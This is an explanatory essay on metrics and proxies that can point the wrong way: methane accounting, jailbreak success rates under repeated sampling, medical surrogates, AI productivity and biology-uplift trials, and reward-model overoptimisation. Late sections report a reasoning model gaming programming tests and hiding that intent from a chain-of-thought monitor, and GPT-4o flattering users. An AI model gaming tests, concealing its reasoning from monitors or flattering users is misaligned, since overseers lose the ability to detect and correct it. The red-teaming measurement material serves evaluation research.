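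In another simulation, Lynch and colleagues stopped emissions of either methane or carbon dioxide after 50 years, and of the other gas after 100. Stopping methane first brought quick cooling, but temperatures then rose again because carbon dioxide was still accumulating. Stopping carbon dioxide first did less to limit warming in the early decades but led to a lower temperature in the long run. Both plans had the same total emissions under GWP100.

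GWP* is an alternative that ties methane's carbon dioxide equivalent mainly to changes in the rate of emission. Oxford Martin School's *Climate metrics under ambitious mitigation* (2017) explains the original version. A permanent rise of one tonne per year in methane emissions counts as a single release of 100 × GWP100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a permanent fall counts as a removal of the same size. Lynch and colleagues use a later version that measures the change over 20 years and gives it a weight of 0.75. The other 0.25 goes to current emissions, because the climate is still responding slowly to past increases. If E is this year's methane and E₂₀ is the amount emitted 20 years ago, the equivalent is

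GWP100 × [0.75 × 100 × (E − E₂₀)/20 + 0.25E] = GWP100 × (4E − 3.75E₂₀).

A hypothetical cattle farm emitted 100 tonnes of methane a year two decades ago and emits 80 tonnes a year now. The IPCC's GWP100 for non-fossil methane is 27.0. By the conventional method, the farm emits 80 × 27 = 2,160 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent this year. Under GWP*, the figure is (320 − 375) × 27 = −1,485 tonnes. It is negative because the farm's contribution to warming is shrinking.

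The GWP* figure is zero when E is 3.75/4 of E₂₀, a fall of 6.25% over 20 years or about 0.3% a year. Faster declines count as cooling. A farm with constant emissions gets a quarter of its conventional figure, and a new farm gets four times its conventional figure for its first 20 years. The Oxford Martin School briefing shows a scenario with ambitious emission cuts in which total GWP* emissions reach zero in 2060, just as temperature peaks, while the conventional total keeps rising after temperature has stabilised.

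### Objections to GWP*

Meinshausen and Nicholls (2022), in *GWP\* is a model, not a metric*, argue that GWP* is the method that gives the wrong sign. They think a metric should measure how much warming a tonne of gas causes compared with not emitting it. For methane, that amount is always positive. The farm's 80 tonnes this year therefore cause warming, even though its 100 tonnes in the past caused more.

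The formula does reflect this if we compare keeping the farm with closing it. With no emissions this year, the GWP* figure would be −375 × 27 = −10,125 tonnes, so keeping the remaining cattle adds 8,640 tonnes. It would be wrong to treat −1,485 tonnes as the effect of this year's emissions, for example by letting the farmer sell it as an offset. GWP* estimates whether a source's total contribution to warming is rising or falling, while GWP100 estimates the effect of emitting one more tonne. Because they estimate different quantities, they can have different signs without either being wrong.

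Meinshausen and Nicholls also object that GWP* is noisy, because it in effect assumes that each change in methane emissions will last for a century and so magnifies small fluctuations. From 1986 to 1989, New Zealand's total greenhouse gas emissions rose by 1.5% under the conventional method but fell by 29% or 38% under GWP*, depending on the version. Over 1990–2018, the two methods gave almost the same trend. A government with annual targets could meet or miss them because of a few unusual years on its farms.

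Another objection to GWP* is that it is unfair, because it compares each country with its own past. A country that has long emitted a lot of methane gets credit for a small reduction, while a poor country is penalized heavily for growth from a low level. *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level* (Rogelj and Schleussner, 2019) calculated methane emissions per person in 2015 using both methods, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

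| Country | GWP100 | GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The average American was responsible for nearly twice as much methane as the average person in China, yet GWP* gives the United States a negative figure and China a positive one. Australia fell from third highest among the countries compared to one of the lowest. When Rogelj and Schleussner replaced each country's own past emissions with other baselines, such as an equal share per person or zero emissions, some national figures changed more than tenfold. They recommend using GWP* only for the world as a whole.

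Lynch and colleagues accept that long-standing emitters keep temperatures higher than they would otherwise be. They suggest that adding up GWP* over a country's whole history would show this responsibility, which can't be seen in an annual figure. That would answer part of the fairness objection, but it needs good historical records and would not reduce the noise.

### One attempt and many attempts

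Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request and then comply when it receives the same request again. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a particular request succeeds. If attempts are independent, the probability that all N of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

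ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all the requests in the test. ASR@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate.

Imagine two models. Model A gives a harmful answer 5% of the time on every request. Model B gives one 50% of the time on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. Their curves are

A: 1 − 0.95^N

B: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^N).

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
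|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | A |
| 2 | 9.8% | 15.0% | A |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.8% | A |
| 5 | 22.6% | 19.4% | B |
| 10 | 40.1% | 20.0% | B |
| 100 | 99.4% | 20.0% | B |

A looks safer than B with up to four attempts and less safe with five or more. After 100 attempts, an attacker would have succeeded on almost every request with A, but still only a fifth with B.

The crossing depends on how p varies between requests as well as on its mean. A third model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on every request has the same ASR@1 as B, but its ASR@10 is 65% and B's is 20%. Extra attempts can at most double the success rate on a request that succeeds half the time, and they have no effect on a request that never succeeds. They raise the success rate by the largest factor where p is small but above zero. If two models have the same mean p, the one whose harmful answers are concentrated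 in a few requests therefore has a lower ASR@N than the one whose harmful answers are spread evenly.

A request that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Similarly, if a judge occasionally mistakes a refusal for compliance, the chance of recording at least one false success grows with the number of attempts.

### Predicting the curve from a small test

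Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes 1,000 attempts on every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict it from about 100. Estimating p for each request from the small test and putting it into the formula above tends to underestimate ASR@1000. For example, a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The estimate of p would then be zero, and the formula would predict no success in any number of attempts, although the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 99%.

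Feng and colleagues instead model how p is distributed across requests. They use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a small a means that many requests have a p very close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the expected share of requests that survive N attempts. For large N it is approximately

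1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−a),

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. The share of requests still unanswered therefore shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of attempts doubles. If a is 0.16, each doubling removes about 10% of the remaining requests, and if a is 0.81 it removes about 43%.

The most accurate version of their method uses the small test to estimate a and also to fix the starting point. With n attempts per request in the small test,

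ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

For example, if ASR@100 is 80% and a is 0.37, the predicted ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.37, or about 91%.

To check their predictions, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, for each of 12 combinations of attack method, model and automated judge. The combinations covered three attack methods, two models and two judges. Their predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, the obvious method predicted 67.0% and theirs predicted 82.5%, while the true value was 88.6%. Their method also tended to underestimate.

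The curves crossed in these experiments too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the ADV-LLM attack had a higher success rate than the text augmentation attack on a single attempt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The table gives results from one of the two judges. Its single-attempt figures are the means of the fitted distributions, and its figures for 1,000 attempts are measurements.

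| Attack and model | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 75% |
| Text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% |
| Text augmentation on Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 98% |

In the last two rows, the models' ranking reverses. Against the same attack, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B looks about three times as safe as GPT-4.1-mini on one attempt but slightly less safe on 1,000. With the other judge, Llama also loses its large single-attempt advantage but does not fall behind, and the two models are almost level at 1,000 attempts (88.0% for Llama and 88.6% for GPT-4.1-mini).

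The Beta model passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. It implies that ASR@N approaches 100% for every model, because it assigns every request a nonzero success probability. This assumption fails for Model B in the earlier example. Feng and colleagues extend the Beta model so that a fixed share of requests never succeeds and the curve levels off below 100%. A small test often cannot distinguish such requests from ones with a tiny p, so extrapolation is least reliable for the models that look safest.

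They also propose reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen ASR. For text augmentation on Llama-3.1-8B, it took 484 attempts per request to reach 95%. This number is easy to interpret, but it is only one point on a curve. In the example of models A and B, an attacker needs four attempts with A and two with B to reach an ASR of 15%. To reach 25%, the attacker needs six attempts with A and never reaches it with B.

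### Comparisons that mix numbers of attempts

Crossing curves can mislead evaluators even when both sides get the same number of attempts, and in some published comparisons the numbers differ. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one such comparison by Huang and colleagues, who tested attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack, generation exploitation, and 0.31 for GCG, an established attack.

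For their attack, Huang and colleagues drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge accepted it. For GCG, they drew one response. An attack that worked on 0.56% of attempts for every request would reach an ASR of 0.89 if the best of 392 attempts counted. The gap between 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG therefore doesn't show which is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to one between two-year survival under one treatment and three-year survival under another.

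To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, they then drew 49 responses to each of the original study's 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The settings included temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The single-attempt attack success rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

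The distribution of p explains the difference. As temperature increased, the probability of success fell for many requests, but more requests moved from practically zero to a slightly higher value. The two changes roughly cancelled out in the mean, but not over 49 attempts, where even a slight rise from zero makes at least one success much more likely. An evaluator with only the single-attempt results would conclude that temperature hardly matters, while one with only the repeated results would conclude that raising it makes the model much less safe.

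Repeated attempts can also account for much of the apparent power of elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, each allowed about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of sending the original request once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, at a high temperature, the baseline's ASR on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and many had scored below 0.6. The comparison is approximate because the judges were not identical, and the 160-request benchmark includes several harmless requests. Still, if a method does not beat simple repetition, there is no evidence that it adds anything.

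The names of these metrics are also inconsistent. "Top-1" sometimes means the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks worked, and sometimes means the ASR of the single attack that worked best overall. If three attacks each succeed on a different third of the requests, the ASR is 100% by the first definition and 33% by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers leave the definition unclear and omit the calculation from their published code, so readers often cannot tell what was measured.

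### Choosing the number of attempts

The appropriate N depends on who might cause the harm and what they need. ASR@1 suits a user who asks once and accepts the reply. A few attempts represent someone who rephrases a request after a refusal. Feng and colleagues argue for a large N because attackers can automate thousands of attempts, but cost and account suspensions for repeated harmful requests limit this.

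A large N is also appropriate only if the attacker needs just one success and can recognise it. Both may be true of someone who wants working malicious code and can test each version by running it. An attacker who wants dangerous technical instructions may have no way to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. A fraudster who needs thousands of different messages cares about the share of attempts that succeed, which is closer to ASR@1.

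It also matters whether the attempts concern one goal or many. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues consider a stream of attacks in which each one has a randomly chosen goal. The probability of at least one success in N such attacks is

1 − (1 − m)^N,

where m is the mean of p. How p varies between requests no longer matters, so the curves for two models with different means never cross. Ten attacks on randomly chosen goals succeed at least once with a probability of 40% for model A and 65% for model B, and A remains safer for any number of attacks.

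A provider should therefore prefer A if it wants to limit the number of harmful answers across all its traffic, and B if it worries mainly about a persistent attacker who wants one particular answer and can try five times or more.

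## Effects that the proxy does not register

A proxy with sensible weights and a suitable time horizon can still give the wrong sign if the intervention also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. For example, a drug may correct an abnormal test result while damaging another organ. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Instead of measuring an outcome such as death, they often measure a *surrogate*, a proxy such as blood glucose that is available sooner or costs less to measure.

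### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, points out that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome have a strong positive correlation.

A linear model shows how. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, let S be the surrogate and let Y be the outcome, with higher values better for both. Then

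S = aT + noise

Y = bS − dT + noise,

where a is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, b is the surrogate's effect on the outcome, and d is the harm that the treatment does by other routes. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the treatment's total effect on the outcome:

ab − d.

If a and b are both positive, the treatment improves the surrogate and that improvement helps patients, but the treatment still does net harm whenever d is larger than ab. Suppose a heart drug removes 10 irregular beats per hour, and each beat removed prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients. Based on the surrogate, we would expect 20 fewer deaths per 1,000. If the drug's toxicity kills 30 patients per 1,000, the drug actually causes 10 more deaths per 1,000 than it prevents. Measuring the heartbeats more accurately would not reveal the harm from toxicity.

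With that toxicity, the drug would have to remove 15 beats per hour for its benefit to offset its harm. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on a surrogate that predicts a real benefit. Estimating it reliably takes several earlier trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, according to *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025). The estimate is useful only if the new drug resembles the ones in those trials, since a more toxic drug has a higher threshold.

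The paradox can also arise without any direct harm, if an unmeasured common cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Let W be a patient's general fitness, and suppose that

S = 2T + W + noise

Y = −S + 4W + noise.

Raising the surrogate harms patients here, but fitter patients have higher surrogate values and also live longer. If W and the noise in S vary equally, then among patients on the same treatment, those with one more point of S have half a point more of W on average. Their average outcome is therefore better by −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1 point. A doctor who sees this correlation would expect the treatment, which raises S by 2, to improve the outcome by 2. The treatment instead worsens the outcome by 2, because it raises S without making anyone fitter.

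A common cause can also hide direct harm from a standard check. The Prentice criterion tests whether treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value have the same outcomes, which would suggest that the treatment works only through the surrogate. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that passes this check. The treatment raises the surrogate by 1, which improves the outcome by 1, but it also directly lowers the outcome by 2, so its total effect is −1. Each point of a hidden factor raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 4. At any given surrogate value, treated patients have on average half a point less of this factor, because the treatment supplied part of that value. This improves their outcomes by 2, which cancels the direct harm, so treated and untreated patients have the same average outcome.

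*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, a 2016 paper, notes that the paradox can occur even when the treatment improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate causes better outcomes on average. One reason is that these effects may occur in different people. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 1 in 70 of 100 patients, and each point worsens their outcomes by 1. It doesn't change the surrogate in the other 30, whose outcomes would improve by 5 per point. On average, the treatment raises the surrogate by 0.7, and raising the surrogate by one point in everyone would improve the outcome by (70 × −1 + 30 × 5)/100 = 0.8, but the treatment worsens the outcome by 0.7.

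*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of candidate surrogates, reports that VanderWeele proposed a question about each of these routes. Might the treatment harm patients directly? Might a common cause explain why the surrogate goes with better outcomes? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whom the surrogate affects? Answering "probably not" to all three gives more confidence in the surrogate, but the answers depend on judgement.

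### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Three conditions together guarantee that a randomised treatment does not harm patients on average:

- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards or leaves it unchanged. For any threshold, at least as large a share of treated patients as of untreated ones exceeds it.
- In at least one of the two groups, patients with higher surrogate values have outcomes that are at least as good on average.
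- At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated patients.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose that better outcomes go with higher surrogate values among untreated patients. If these patients had the treated patients' surrogate values but kept their own relationship between surrogate and outcome, their average outcome would be no worse. Switching to the treated patients' relationship cannot lower the average either, because treated patients do at least as well at every surrogate value. The result is the treated group's average, which is therefore at least as high as the untreated group's. A similar argument works if better outcomes go with higher surrogate values only in the treated group.

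In the example with general fitness, treated patients do 4 points worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value, so the last condition fails. A trial that measured both S and Y could detect this without measuring W.

Hsiao and colleagues describe two limits. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that violates them may still give the right sign. Researchers can also check the conditions only in a trial that measured the outcome, but they use surrogates to avoid measuring the outcome in later trials. Relying on a check from an earlier trial assumes that the surrogate and the outcome are related in the same way in the new one. Hsiao and colleagues propose testing how much this relationship would have to change before the treatment became harmful. If a small change is enough, a good surrogate result does not justify confidence in the treatment.

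*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a surrogate that correlates with the outcome in individual patients from one whose average response to treatment predicts, across trials, the treatment's average effect on the outcome. A surrogate used to make decisions about a drug must be of the second kind.

A correct average can still hide harm to individual patients. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which a treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and improving the surrogate never harms anyone. The treatment raises the share of patients with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, helping 26.5% of patients but harming 23.5% through effects that bypass the surrogate. They mention warfarin as a real drug with a similar conflict, because it prevents strokes but causes dangerous bleeding in some patients.

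### Heart rhythm drugs that raised mortality

Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saves lives. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes patients with few or no symptoms and at least six extra beats per hour. The investigators first tried up to three drugs on each patient. Of the 2,309 people who had entered this phase, 1,727 had their extra beats suppressed by one of the drugs, and only they were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The proxy, the rate of extra beats, had therefore already improved in every patient whom the trial randomised.

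After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reported a final count of 63 deaths with the drugs and 26 with the placebo.

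| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, the problem the drugs were supposed to control. Nonfatal events, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so adding them to the surrogate would not have revealed the danger.

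The investigators did not know how the drugs killed people. In terms of the linear model, they had measured ab − d but not its parts. Suppressing extra beats may have helped somewhat while the drugs did greater harm in another way, or the beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, with b close to zero. Ma and colleagues repeat a claim that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people. That number comes from the writer Thomas Moore, not from CAST, which recorded 89 deaths in total.

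Surrogates do not always fail this badly. Hsiao and colleagues compare two other drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved based on surrogates. The diabetes drug Jardiance lowered blood glucose, and later results showed it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab reduced plaque in the brain, but in their account, later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

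The aducanumab result is null because the evidence does not establish that the outcome changed in either direction. A reversal requires evidence that the outcome got worse. In the linear model, the total effect can be near zero either because the surrogate does not influence the outcome or because a direct harm cancels out a real benefit.

### Developers who believed AI had made them faster

Trials of AI tools can compare proxies with outcomes in the same way. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take, and then a simulated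 coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it.

The trial estimated the change in completion time as

(average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

| Basis of the estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
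| Times recorded for each task | +19% |

For a task that takes two hours without AI, the developers' estimate after the study implies about 1 hour 36 minutes with AI, while the recorded times imply about 2 hours 23 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the study found a slowdown, not just the absence of a speedup, though the lower end is close to zero.

The recorded times were also the developers' own reports, but reporting how long a task took is easier than estimating how long it would have taken under different conditions. Nobody did the same task both ways, so developers had no direct comparison to correct their impressions. Random assignment made that comparison possible across the whole set of tasks. Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the developers had spent their time.

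The researchers warn against applying the result to all programmers, because the developers knew their code very well, the projects had high standards, and the tools dated from early 2025. Completion time is only one part of productivity, but it avoids a weakness of measures such as lines of code or the number of submitted changes, which can rise because AI writes wordier code or because developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

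Those measures can also miss work that AI creates for other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. For agents, they attribute the gap to code review. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers produced 30% more code, but the average review took 10.48 days instead of 7.03, and completed software did not increase by a statistically significant amount. The count of code did not include the additional reviewing.

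METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. For the original developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

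METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has 10 equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 31%, but if the developer submits only the seven tasks, the trial will measure 10%.

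METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged participation. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks that AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The slowdown in the original trial is therefore a poor guide to the effect of newer tools. But the developers in that trial misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

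Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) separately surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for questions about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can overstate value because people start doing unimportant tasks that AI makes quick. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, although the project hardly needed it.

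Even the questions about value rely on people's impressions. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have corrected for a common bias or overcorrected for it, and their work may also differ from other people's. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had each given at least two estimates of tenfold gains or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

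### Language model help in a biology laboratory

A trial in biology compared three kinds of evidence about whether AI could help novices acquire dangerous skills. Tests of knowledge had suggested that it might, since by mid-2025 leading language models outperformed experts on some tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But written tests do not measure whether a novice can ask for the right help, recognise a wrong answer and do the work by hand.

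*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled parts of a longer procedure. The models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

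Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher rate.

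The result is therefore null. It contradicts the large benefit that many people had expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. But the result is not good evidence that the models did harm. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the group with language models. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, this group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of one task. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with language models also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference was not quite statistically significant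 in the full group.

The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they may seem because they are not independent tests. Someone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task can persist through the rest. Hong and colleagues devised this detailed count to capture progress that their main outcome missed. The count may show a real benefit that would have produced more completions with more time, or it may show that models help people start a task without helping them past its hardest part. On one task, people with models requested their first materials sooner but chose the correct ones at about the same rate as people without models.

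The statistical method changed the direction of the estimated effect on the core tasks. A model that combined information from all five tasks put the success rate with AI at 1.32 times the rate without it, instead of 0.79 times. Its 95% credible interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35, and both estimates are compatible with AI either raising or lowering the success rate. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is useful as an estimate but less convincing as a test.

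Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to rate them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because hand techniques are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

Knowledge tests, progress through steps and completed work measure different stages between a model's answers and what a person can do with them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers an intermediate stage by having novices answer biology tests and complete computer-based tasks with a model's help. A gain there would not show that novices could do the manual work. The laboratory trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a complete project. It also tested models from mid-2025,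 and Hong and colleagues caution against treating its result as a worst-case estimate of risk.

### Optimising a proxy until it fails

In these trials, people measured a proxy without training anything to maximise it. Optimising for a proxy can also change its relationship to the outcome. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, whether in regulation or in training.

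Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. At first, a higher predicted rating usually means a better answer. As training continues, the language model produces more answers that the reward model overrates, such as long or confident ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimising for a proxy affects the score it stands in for. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's ratings, optimised answers to score well on the proxies, and then scored those answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

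They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. One method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the change in the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula was

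R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

with a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling gives the following results.

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | about 150 | +0.8 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | +0.6 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers instead of 150 raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score. Past the gold score's peak, the proxy ranks versions in the wrong order. But the answers at d = 3 are still better than the original model's, so whether the proxy ranks two versions correctly depends on which two an evaluator compares. An evaluator who tested only the original and final versions would miss the decline in the gold score.

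Larger proxy models and more training data produced higher peaks. However, the gold model was itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment shows how one reward model can diverge from another, not when real users would become less satisfied.

A related failure affected real users in 2025, after OpenAI added a reward based on whether people gave ChatGPT's answers a thumbs up or down. The updated GPT-4o model did well in the company's standard offline evaluations and in tests with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. After release, it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said that the new signal had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The episode did not produce a curve like Gao and colleagues', and the effect of the thumbs-up reward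 cannot be isolated because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran a controlled experiment on a reasoning model that was learning to solve programming tasks. The model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Another language model read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and could often detect the cheating because the plan was written there. The share of flagged reasoning was therefore a useful proxy for cheating.

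Baker and colleagues then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but stopped writing down that it intended to, so the monitor missed most of the cheating. They recommended that developers avoid training directly against such a monitor, even if that means accepting some visible misbehaviour, so that the written reasoning remains useful for detecting misbehaviour.

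## Errors made by the grader

The monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment missed more cheating after the model's written reasoning changed. Similarly, the judges used to measure attack success rates can be more accurate on one model's responses than on another's, so the safer model can end up with the higher measured rate.

### How errors change the measured rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmful. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, the judge correctly flags a share TPR of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore give the expected measured rate as

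expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a true attack success rate of 20% produces an expected measured rate of 18% + 8% = 26%, and a true rate of 40% produces 36% + 6% = 42%. The same formula applies to any judge that gives yes-or-no labels, including one used to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

If the judge has the same error rates on systems A and B, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

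ASR(B) − ASR(A) = (TPR − FPR) × (α(B) − α(A)).

Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that flags responses at random, and negative for one that flags harmless responses more often than harmful ones. As long as J is positive, the expected difference has the right sign, even if the judge is inaccurate. But the expected difference is proportional to J, so noise can reverse it more easily when J is small. With a J of 0.2, a true difference of 10 points becomes an expected difference of 2 points, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many requests as with a perfect judge.

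A judge that does better than chance can reverse the expected order of two systems only if its error rates differ between them. In the following invented example, the judge flags 90% of harmful responses from both models but wrongly flags far more of A's harmless responses than the other model's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 20% |
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FPR | 0.25 | 0.05 |
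| Harmful responses flagged (share of all responses) | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Harmless responses flagged (share of all responses) | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Measured ASR | 31.5% | 22.0% |

Model A gives half as many harmful responses as Model B, but its measured rate is nearly 10 points higher. This could happen if A tends to discuss the dangerous subject at length before declining, while B refuses in a sentence.

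If B's figures stay fixed, A looks less safe than B whenever the judge's false positive rate on A is above about 14%. Differences in the true positive rate matter less here because few of the responses are harmful. If the false positive rate were 5% for both models, the judge's true positive rate on B would have to fall from 90% to below 47.5% before the order reversed.

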